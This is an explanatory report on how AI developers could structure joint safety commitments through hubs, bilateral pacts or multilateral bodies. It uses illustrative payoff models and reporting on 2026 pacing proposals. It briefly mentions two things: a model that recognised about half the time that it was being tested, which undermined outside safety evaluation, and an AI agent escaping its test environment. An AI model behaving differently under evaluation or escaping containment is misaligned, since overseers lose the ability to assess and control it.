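# How AI developers can organise shared safety commitments: hubs, bilateral agreements and multilateral bodies

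## Developer coalitions and the three ways to arrange them

A developer coalition is a group of companies that train AI models and have made safety commitments to one another or to a common body. A commitment can be small, such as telling the other members about a newly found flaw, or large, such as holding back a finished model until outsiders have tested it. A company can also make commitments alone, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In a coalition, a company owes its commitments to someone who can respond if it breaks them.

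Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made an early case for cooperation between AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. The subject became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. In November, states and AI companies signed a joint text in Paris. One of its premises is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

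Developers can arrange a coalition in three basic ways. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, each developer makes commitments and reports to one central party, not directly to the other developers. A bilateral agreement binds only the two developers that make it. In a multilateral body, all members sign one text and decide together under common rules. This section first explains why companies might need any such arrangement even if they all want safe AI.

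### Free riding between two developers

Careful development takes money and, above all, time. Askell and colleagues count among its costs testing, data collection, research into social effects and the sales a company gives up by choosing not to build certain products. Delay hurts most where being first is a large advantage, because the first company can make it harder for customers to switch and can hire scarce researchers before its rivals do. They acknowledge that they are assuming this advantage exists. In some markets later entrants do better because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, so a company there loses less by being careful.

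Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people other than the developer. An AI accident can hurt someone who never bought the product, and a large enough one could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Buyers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so they won't reliably pay extra for it. Drug makers, like AI developers, gain from getting to market early, yet they generally don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. Few laws were aimed at AI when they wrote in 2019, and there are more now.

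A developer's safeguards also benefit its rivals. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which two companies with similar products negotiate an informal standard against misuse. The worst outcome for either company is to enforce strict safeguards while the other quietly loosens its own, because it loses risky but lucrative customers and the danger stays high. The best outcome is to loosen its safeguards while the other enforces, because it gains those customers and its rival's safeguards still keep many criminals out. If both enforce, each gets a decent outcome between these two.

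A numerical example with five invented developers, A to E, makes the trap easier to see. All figures are illustrative. A and B lead the field, C follows some way behind, and D and E are smaller. A and B must each decide whether to spend three extra months testing a model before release. Testing costs the developer that does it 3 units of profit, but is worth 2 units to each of A and B because a serious accident at either company would hurt both.

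| Illustrative payoffs (A's first, then B's) | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both test, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If A tests alone, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2. B is then free riding, which means it benefits from the safety others provide but contributes none itself. Whatever B does, A is 1 unit better off skipping, and the same goes for B. So both skip and get 0, although they would each get 1 if both tested.

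Both companies care about safety (each values the other's testing at 2), and both understand the situation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that free riding leads to too little investment in AI safety in general, even when everyone recognises the shared benefit. Adding companies doesn't remove the incentive to skip testing. If all five developers test, and each test is still worth 2 to everyone, each developer gets 5 × 2 − 3 = 7. If one drops out, it gets 8, and the four that still test get 5 each.

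Would it help if A trusted B? Askell and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will test. A should test if

*p* × (both test) + (1 − *p*) × (only A tests) > *p* × (only B tests) + (1 − *p*) × (neither tests),

where each bracketed outcome stands for A's payoff. With the figures above, the left side comes to 2*p* − 1 and the right side to 2*p*. Skipping wins by 1 even if A is certain that B will test, so trust alone achieves nothing here. It starts to matter once something changes the payoffs. Suppose a developer that skips while the other tests loses 1.5 units in penalties or cancelled contracts, which brings its payoff down from 2 to 0.5. A should now test if 2*p* − 1 > 0.5*p*, that is, if it thinks B more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A coalition therefore has to alter what cheating pays, and also to give each member grounds for believing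 that the others will comply.

### When a promise is worth keeping

A promise to test does not by itself change the payoffs in the table, so A would make the promise and then skip the test. A needs a reason to keep the promise, and the simplest is that A and B will deal with each other again.

Suppose the two developers face the same choice with every new model, and each tests as long as the other always has, but stops for good once the other skips a test. A developer that cheats gains 1 unit now (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 unit in every later round. If profit in the next round is worth a fraction *δ* of the same profit today, keeping the promise for ever is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) and cheating is worth 2. The promise holds if *δ* is at least one half. An agreement like this is self-enforcing, meaning that it needs no court because each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond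 to a breach.

Askell and colleagues think that single-round tables make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, for this reason. They acknowledge in a note that their argument weakens if progress is fast enough, because the race then becomes more like a single round and a threat about next time loses its force. They also concede that real companies have more than two options. A company can test somewhat less than it promised, or fall short without intending to, and if the agreement is vague, its partner may not know whether to call that a breach. The arithmetic above leaves out these complications by assuming that each developer sees at once what the other did.

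Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a fuller version. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while a safety threshold, standing for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between the two. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on what they call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

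- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two level firms cannot keep pacing for ever, because either gains by breaking off to race.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless is no longer stable. A leader does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

In their worked example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down alone until a racing rival catches up gets 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing straight away. Even this small loss means that a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.

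A coalition has most to offer in that middle range, where each firm will slow down without being forced if it has good reason to expect the other to do the same. If the hazard is low, an agreement between profit-seeking firms won't last unless an outsider changes their payoffs. It is hard to say how much of this applies to real companies, because the model has only two firms and assumes both can see exactly how far development has outrun safety, which nobody can measure today. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and unless the hazard is high, a long enough delay makes pacing unsustainable.

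### The three shapes as networks

Draw A to E as five dots, and join two parties with a line whenever an agreement runs directly between them.

Five developers that each sign with a separate hub need 5 agreements. If one of the five is the hub, they need 4, because the hub needs no agreement with itself. If every pair signs, they need 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10. In a multilateral body, all five sign one text. For ten developers, the first three figures become 10, 9 and 45, and the multilateral body still has one text.

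These numbers measure how many agreements somebody has to negotiate and maintain, but not how strong the agreements are. A line also means something different in each shape. B owes its promises to the hub, so if B breaks one, D has no standing to complain unless the hub's rules provide for it. An agreement between A and B may make C safer, but C cannot enforce it. In a multilateral body, each member owes the same duties to all the others, so a single text covers all ten pairs.

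Bilateral agreements do not have to link every pair of developers, either. The two leaders, A and B, could sign an agreement with each other and with no one else.

A multilateral body usually hires staff and opens an office, so on paper it resembles a hub, but its members make the rules together instead of leaving them to a central party. A shared text with no body behind it, such as the Paris text (also known as the Paris Call), is only part of the way to a multilateral body. Six states and ten AI companies had signed the Paris text, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

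### Four meanings of "hub-and-spoke"

People use "hub and spoke" for arrangements that have little in common beyond the shape of their diagrams, so it helps to name the hub each time.

The hub can be a neutral body, meaning one that is neither a developer nor a government. An example would be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which its founders hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. "Neutral" describes the body's position in the network and doesn't guarantee that it will act neutrally when developers pay for it.

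A government agency can also be the hub, signing a separate agreement with each company. Their terms may differ, and no company has to know what the others signed. The US government acted as the hub in 2023, when it obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July and eight more in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

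The hub can also be a dominant member with its own partners. For example, A might let C, D and E use its safety tools if they accept its testing rules. A would then write the terms and read everyone's reports, but no one would check A's own conduct unless the partners had bargained for that in return.

In competition law, "hub-and-spoke" describes a form of collusion. Rivals who never speak to each other deal with the same supplier or customer, who passes assurances between them, for instance that all will raise prices together. American courts call the understanding among the rivals the rim of the wheel. A safety hub looks uncomfortably similar from outside because it also sits between competitors and receives information from all of them.

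The payoff table for two developers tempted to skip a test also fits two shops tempted to undercut an agreed price. The public gains when the shops fail to cooperate, and Askell and colleagues note that competition law exists partly to preserve such rivalry. They add that companies can agree on a level of safety investment and still compete on everything else. But in September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He said he disagreed about who should write the rules, not about whether AI needs them. Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later.

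### Existing and planned arrangements

| Date | Arrangement | Shape | In a few words |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Multilateral body | Industry group with four founding companies |
| July and September 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Government hub | Seven companies, then eight more |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Common text | Sixteen companies at the start |
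| August 2024 | US agency now called CAISI | Government hub | Separate testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Government hub and common text | Signatories deal with the EU's AI Office |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation | Pair | Each tested the other's models |
| September 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Neutral hub | Planned by three companies |
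| September 2026 | White House Accord | Common text | Six companies; voluntary |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Common text | States and companies together |

The labels in the third column are approximate, because real arrangements mix the shapes. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to its members, but it works as a hub when it passes information to lawmakers and academics, which is one of its aims (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*). The planned authority would begin as an agreement among three rivals and then act as a hub. It would exist alongside a government hub, CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department and already tests some models. How the two would divide the work was still undecided, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

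A coalition can arrange different commitments in different ways, so it is often more accurate to classify each commitment than the coalition as a whole. In a coalition of five developers, for example, two might exchange test results under a bilateral agreement, while all five report accidents to a neutral hub and vote together on what counts as an accident.

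## Deciding what is promised and who has to take part

The founders of a coalition have to settle early what each member will give up and which companies must join for the deal to be worthwhile. These questions are linked because a developer may well warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw even if they don't do the same, but it is unlikely to stop a large training run unless they stop too.

### What each promise costs

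Sharing safety findings is usually the easiest promise to make. The developer has already done the research, so it only has to write up the result and give up any advantage it had from keeping it from rivals. Companies share some findings without an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy published safety techniques and match each other's good practices to attract staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

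A minimum testing standard is a bigger commitment. The major developers already test their models before release, but acting on a bad or unclear result is harder. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was in a test. A rule that only required outside testing would have allowed this, so the founders need to write down what a developer must do if the testers find a problem or can't reach a verdict.

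A capability checkpoint ties a duty to something a model can do. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate. Its developer would then have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. Developers can't know when they sign how much delay this will cause. There is none until a model reaches the checkpoint, and then there could be months, starting with whichever developer is ahead. If developer A reaches the checkpoint in March and developer B in June, A waits while B catches up. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to share this burden. When one developer's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the others pause related work once they hear of it, so developer D may have to stop because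 of something A found.

Developers could also limit what goes into a model. Holland & Knight list three candidates from Amodei's proposals: the computing power used for training, the way training runs are organised, and the use of AI to improve AI. The last is the hardest to measure. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs.

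Anthropic has tried a small version of such a limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company can keep using its older models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off, which he thinks is optimistic, and six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

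A joint pause is the most demanding promise and needs the most institutional support. Developers would have to confirm that their rivals had stopped, agree on what counts as too fast, and give some body the authority to call the pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that none of this existed in June 2026. The founders also have to say whether they are pausing development or only release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, expected research to continue but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only delays release loses sales, but it can still use the model internally to build the next one. A pause on releases would therefore do little about self-improvement, which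 is one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down.

In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

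### Amodei's three steps and the employees' letter

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in which each step needs more parties than the one before:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) the means to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, including possible waivers of competition law.
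3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. The promises within the third step also vary in how demanding they are. The New Indian Express lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Amodei doesn't currently advocate a full pause, and in his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

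Employees of the leading companies had asked for something more preliminary on 28 July 2026, in an open letter also titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter's starting point is that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary.

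The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

None of this required any company to slow down. It may have made each company a little more confident that its rivals would go along with a slowdown, but it did not change the rewards for cheating. Two days after the letter, Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in its title is the one that A and B faced over testing.

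### How many developers will join

Economists studied a similar problem in price cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues (1983) called a cartel stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) applied the same test to countries that each pay to cut their own pollution but share the benefits. AI developers are in much the same position when they pay for safety work that also benefits others.

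In a new illustrative example, again with developers A to E, complying with the agreement costs a developer 2.5 units. Each developer that complies gives 1 unit of benefit to every developer, including itself.

| Number complying (illustrative) | Each complier gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – |

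The smallest group that gains has three members. If A, B and C comply, each receives 3 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. D and E also receive 3 but give up nothing.

C stays in the agreement because the other members would stop complying if it left. The model assumes that the members decide together whether complying is still worthwhile. Without C, A and B would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and C would get 0 instead of 0.5. D stays out because the other three will comply whether or not it joins, and it gets 3 by staying out but only 1.5 by joining.

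Larger groups don't last, for the same reason that D won't join. By leaving, a member of a group of four can raise its gain from 1.5 to 3, and a member of a group of five can raise its gain from 2.5 to 4. The coalition therefore settles at three members, and the five developers gain 7.5 units in total, compared with 12.5 under full compliance. D and E are better off this way, since they get 3 each and would get only 2.5 if everybody complied.

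The size of the stable group depends on the cost. If complying costs 1.2, two developers are enough to make it worthwhile, so two comply and get 0.8 each, while the other three free ride and get 2 each. If all five had complied, each would have got 3.8. If complying costs 4.5, it is worthwhile only when all five comply. All five do, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett found the same discouraging pattern in his environmental model, where an agreement can hold many signatories together only when they have little to gain from cooperating. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

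If the cost is below 1, a developer's own benefit exceeds it, so the developer will comply even if nobody else does. A promise to warn others about an urgent flaw may well have a cost that low. The founders hardly need to worry about who joins such promises, and can focus their bargaining on those with higher costs.

### Requiring everyone before anyone is bound

The founders can change D's choice with a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only once a stated number or set of developers has joined. If they set the number at five, D can no longer get 3 by staying out, because the agreement won't take effect without it. D gets 2.5 if it and the others join, and 0 if it refuses. The other four face the same choice, so each of the five does better by joining.

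The clause has to cover leaving as well as joining. If the agreement stays in force with four members after one withdraws, E can sign, wait for the agreement to take effect and then leave to collect 4. So the clause should release everyone if membership falls below five.

Requiring all five to sign also lets any one of them stop the safety measures from starting. E's signature is worth 2.5 units to each of the other four, so E can ask for something in return, perhaps lighter testing or some of A's computing power. A developer could also refuse simply because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

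The other four may also not stick to their own clause. Once E has refused, they can write a new agreement that requires only four members and get 1.5 each instead of 0. If E expects this, it gets more by refusing (4) than by joining (2.5). D can then refuse too, because the other three would still rather comply for 0.5 each than have no agreement. A third developer can't do the same, because the remaining two would lose by complying alone. The clause for five works only if the signatories can convince everyone that they won't settle for fewer.

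Legislation would avoid this problem by removing the option to refuse. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". OpenAI also argued in June 2026 that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The American Conservative objects that heavy rules would crush new companies, which can't afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can. Because legislation is also slow, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

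A clause can name particular companies instead of giving a number, though somebody would still have to draw up the list. Anthropic came close to naming companies in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, it said that a pause would hold only if the industry's leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

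### When developers differ and benefits don't reach everyone

In the example all five developers are equal, and no member can keep the benefits of safety from outsiders. Neither assumption fits every promise.

Suppose A and B run the most capable models. Compliance by either gives every developer 2 units, while compliance by C, D or E gives every developer only 0.4. The cost of complying is still 2.5. A and B can form a stable pair. Each gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and if one left, the other would lose by continuing alone and would stop too. Adding C would be wasteful, because its compliance would cost 2.5 and produce a total benefit of only 2 across all five developers. A clause that requires A and B to join is therefore better here than one that requires all five, and it also prevents the small developers from blocking the start. The founders would have to revise the list if C caught up.

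Safety findings differ from testing because members can keep them to themselves. If outsiders get nothing, a fourth developer gets 1.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins, and so does the fifth. The agreement then needs no minimum participation clause. In practice, results leak out and staff change jobs, but the arrangement can survive some leakage. Once all five are in, nobody gains by leaving as long as outsiders receive less than 62.5 per cent of the benefit (2.5 out of 4). Getting from three members to four is harder because outsiders must receive less than half (1.5 out of 3).

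This makes withholding findings from non-members an effective but dangerous way to encourage them to join. If A withholds a method for stopping an AI agent from escaping its test environment, E is more likely to have an accident, which may hurt A. A coalition might reasonably share urgent warnings with everyone and share only with members the tools and detailed research that merely save them money.

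For some dangers, a single outsider can undo everybody else's work. Stopping AI-run AI research at four companies achieves little if the fifth goes on to build a system that nobody can control. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each developer gives up 2.5 units by complying and gets 5 units if all five comply, but nothing otherwise. If the other four comply, the fifth has no reason to free ride, because it gains a net 2.5 by complying and 0 by leaving. But a developer that complies while another doesn't loses 2.5. If it thinks each of the other four will independently comply with probability *p*, it should comply only if 5*p*⁴ is more than 2.5, so *p* must be above about 0.84. The members then mainly need to reassure one another, so good verification matters more than large penalties.

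### Developers abroad and open-weight models

Reassurance won't help with a developer that never joins. An outsider can also take customers from the members while they test or wait. In the first example, three members get 0.5 each. If each outsider takes 0.3 units of business from every member, two outsiders leave each member with 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The agreement is then worthwhile only with at least four members, so if D and E are abroad and won't sign, it isn't worth it for A, B and C to form a coalition.

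China is the obvious case. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he accepts that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. A lead of that size leaves room for a six-week delay, but perhaps not for much more. Amodei hopes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. How much a coalition of American companies can achieve depends largely on which of them is right about the time needed.

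Members might be able to make it harder for outsiders to catch up, because AI development depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this gives those who want to restrain development considerable leverage. Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China. But The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that casts doubt on this approach. In one of the model's four cases, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. That case ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. This finding applies better to a follower that still has enough chips to sprint than to one that has too few to catch up at all.

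Chinese state media have already treated the American proposals as exclusionary. China Daily compared them to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. If the founders want Chinese companies to join later, they might do better to leave some rules open until those companies can help write them.

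Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and change it. They may be willing to test before release, but they can't promise to withdraw a model or watch for misuse afterwards, because they don't control the copies. Tom's Hardware reports that many users are moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so coalition members feel this competition even when they are well ahead. Open-weight developers are also suspicious of the members. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open models in the summer of 2026, although it said it had never advocated a ban on them. A coalition could ask open-weight developers to run tests at a capability checkpoint before release, when a promise from them is most useful.

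### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can also make its own promise conditional on what its rivals do, without signing anything with them. OpenAI did so in 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

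Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

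Conditions like these can hold a coalition together or break it up, depending on how the companies write them. If each of the five developers in the first example announced that it would comply once the other four did, they would have a minimum participation clause for five without a common text. A promise to comply until a rival stops can also work. If all five make that promise and one drops out, the other four stop too, and the developer that dropped out gets 0 instead of 4.

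If the condition covers every competitor, a careless company that never promised anything could release everyone else from their duties. The stable group of three would then collapse because of D and E, even though it could otherwise have tolerated their free riding. It is safer to name the companies whose conduct counts. The developers also need a shared way to establish what a rival has done, because otherwise each company decides for itself whether it is still bound, just when it most wants to be released.

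A condition about leads is also weak when A and B are level, because neither has a significant lead and so neither has to pause, even if both have found the same danger. According to Amodei, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy would seldom require a pause unless a lead of a few months counts as significant. Anthropic can still slow down when its policy doesn't require it, as it did in November, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too can't count on that.

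## Choosing between pairs, a hub and a common body

Once the founders know what they want to promise and who has to take part, they have to decide who signs with whom. Each direct agreement takes staff time and legal fees to maintain, but having more of them means fewer warnings and research results pass through a third party, where they often lose some of their value.

### The connections model

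Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, modelled this trade-off simply, using people who gain from being in touch with one another. A direct link is worth *d* to each person it joins, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. Someone two links away is worth *d*², someone three links away *d*³, and so on. Each person loses *c* for every direct link they keep.

If *d* is 0.5, a direct link is worth 0.5 and a two-step link 0.25. Developers A to E could sign agreements in all ten pairs, or form a star in which A is the hub and the other four link only with A. In the star, B gets 0.5 from A and 0.25 from each of the other three, minus *c* for its one link. A gets 0.5 from each of the four, minus 4*c* for its four links.

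| Cost per link, *c* (illustrative) | All pairs, total | Star, total | A's share of the star | Share of each other developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | −2.0 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | −8.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.35 |

Linking every pair is best while *c* is below 0.25, because two developers each gain 0.25 (0.5 − 0.25) by replacing a two-step link with a direct one. The star is best between 0.25 and 0.875, and having no links is best above 0.875. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no other network, such as a ring or a star with a few extra links, gives a higher total in any of these ranges.

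Even the best network may not last, because a link needs the consent of both sides and either can drop it. At *c* = 0.6 the star yields 2.2 in total, but A, the hub, pays 0.6 for each link and gets 0.5 back. The value A creates by connecting B to C goes to B and C, so A loses 0.4 across its four links and would quit unless the others paid it. If each of the four gives A 0.1, A breaks even and they keep 0.55 each. Payments of 0.21 each would leave all five with 0.44.

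*Core and periphery in networks* describes a related model, in which extra connections also bring diminishing benefits. Its only equilibrium is a star in which the outer members do all the work of forming links. The centre does none of this work and benefits more than anyone else.

A hub can also take so much from its members that they link directly instead. Jackson and Wolinsky worked through a case with three players and equal bargaining power, in which each outer player gives the centre a third of *d*². With *d* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.3, that transfer is about 0.08 and leaves each outer player with 0.37. The two outer players link directly because they then no longer depend on the centre and get 0.4 each, although the total for all three drops from 1.3 to 1.2.

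### A separate neutral hub

The centre of Jackson and Wolinsky's star is a player with something to offer. A neutral body has no models or findings of its own, so a developer that links to it gains only access to the other developers. Their paper doesn't cover this case, so the following arithmetic extends their model.

Five developers need five links to a separate hub, and each link costs *c* at both ends, or 10*c* in all. If the hub passes on value *v* from every developer to each of the other four, the net value is 20*v* − 10*c*. At *c* = 0.3, this equals the 4.0 from linking all pairs when *v* is 0.35, or 70 per cent of the value of a direct link. An ordinary two-step link in the model preserves only 50 per cent, or 0.25, which would reduce the hub's net value to 2.0. The developers also have to cover the hub's share of the link costs, which is 1.5, or 0.3 each.

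How much value gets through the hub depends on what the developers are sharing. A warning about a dangerous flaw may arrive almost intact, and with *v* at 0.45 the hub yields 6.0, well above the pairs. Hands-on help with a difficult experiment hardly gets through, and with *v* at 0.1 the hub's net value is negative. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes a similar distinction between the Frontier Model Forum and direct relationships between developers. He thinks an intermediary can help with general principles, joint policy positions and some information sharing, while direct relationships allow deeper work, binding commitments and the exchange of technical expertise and resources. His list of possible joint projects includes testing each other's models, pooling computing power and building models together for use in safety tests, all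 of which are hard to do through an intermediary.

A coalition can use both a hub and direct links. Suppose the hub passes on 0.35 of each finding's value, but A and B lead the field and value each other's findings more highly than the other members do. A direct link between A and B would add 0.15 per unit of value, and each would give up 0.3 for it, so they should add it if they value each other's findings at more than twice the usual amount.

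A common body needs a different calculation because its members share one text instead of keeping separate links. Suppose each member gets the full 0.5 from each of the other four and gives up *F* to negotiate and run the body. At *c* = 0.3, the body does better than ten pairs if *F* is below 1.2, and better than a star around A if *F* is below 1.08. Whether real founders could keep *F* that low depends mostly on how long they argue over the text.

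These calculations leave out distrust, so a link between two companies that are suing each other costs the same *c* as any other. They also leave out secrecy. More connections never hurt anyone in the model, but in reality A might tell B less if it knew that C would hear of it. The model assumes that every company keeps the promises it signs and that no member can capture the hub, although a body that gets most of its fees from A could easily treat A leniently.

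Of these omitted factors, secrecy can favour a hub, because the hub can remove confidential details before passing on a warning, while the danger of capture counts against one. Jackson and Wolinsky note that if links sometimes fail, people will also care about having a second route, which a star doesn't provide. The figures of 0.25 and 0.875 are therefore no guide to a real negotiation. The more durable lesson is that costly links favour a hub, provided that somebody funds it and most of the value survives passing through it.

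### One promise in four versions

Some promises are to stop work rather than share results. One example is Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which a failed test at one developer also stops related work at the others. They describe four ways to organise much the same promise: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement.

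In the voluntary version, A announces the failure and stops. B to E have no obligation to A, so each decides whether public criticism would hurt more than losing a lead. This sort of pressure can at least produce quick statements. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But those statements did not commit any of them to stop when another company's model failed a test.

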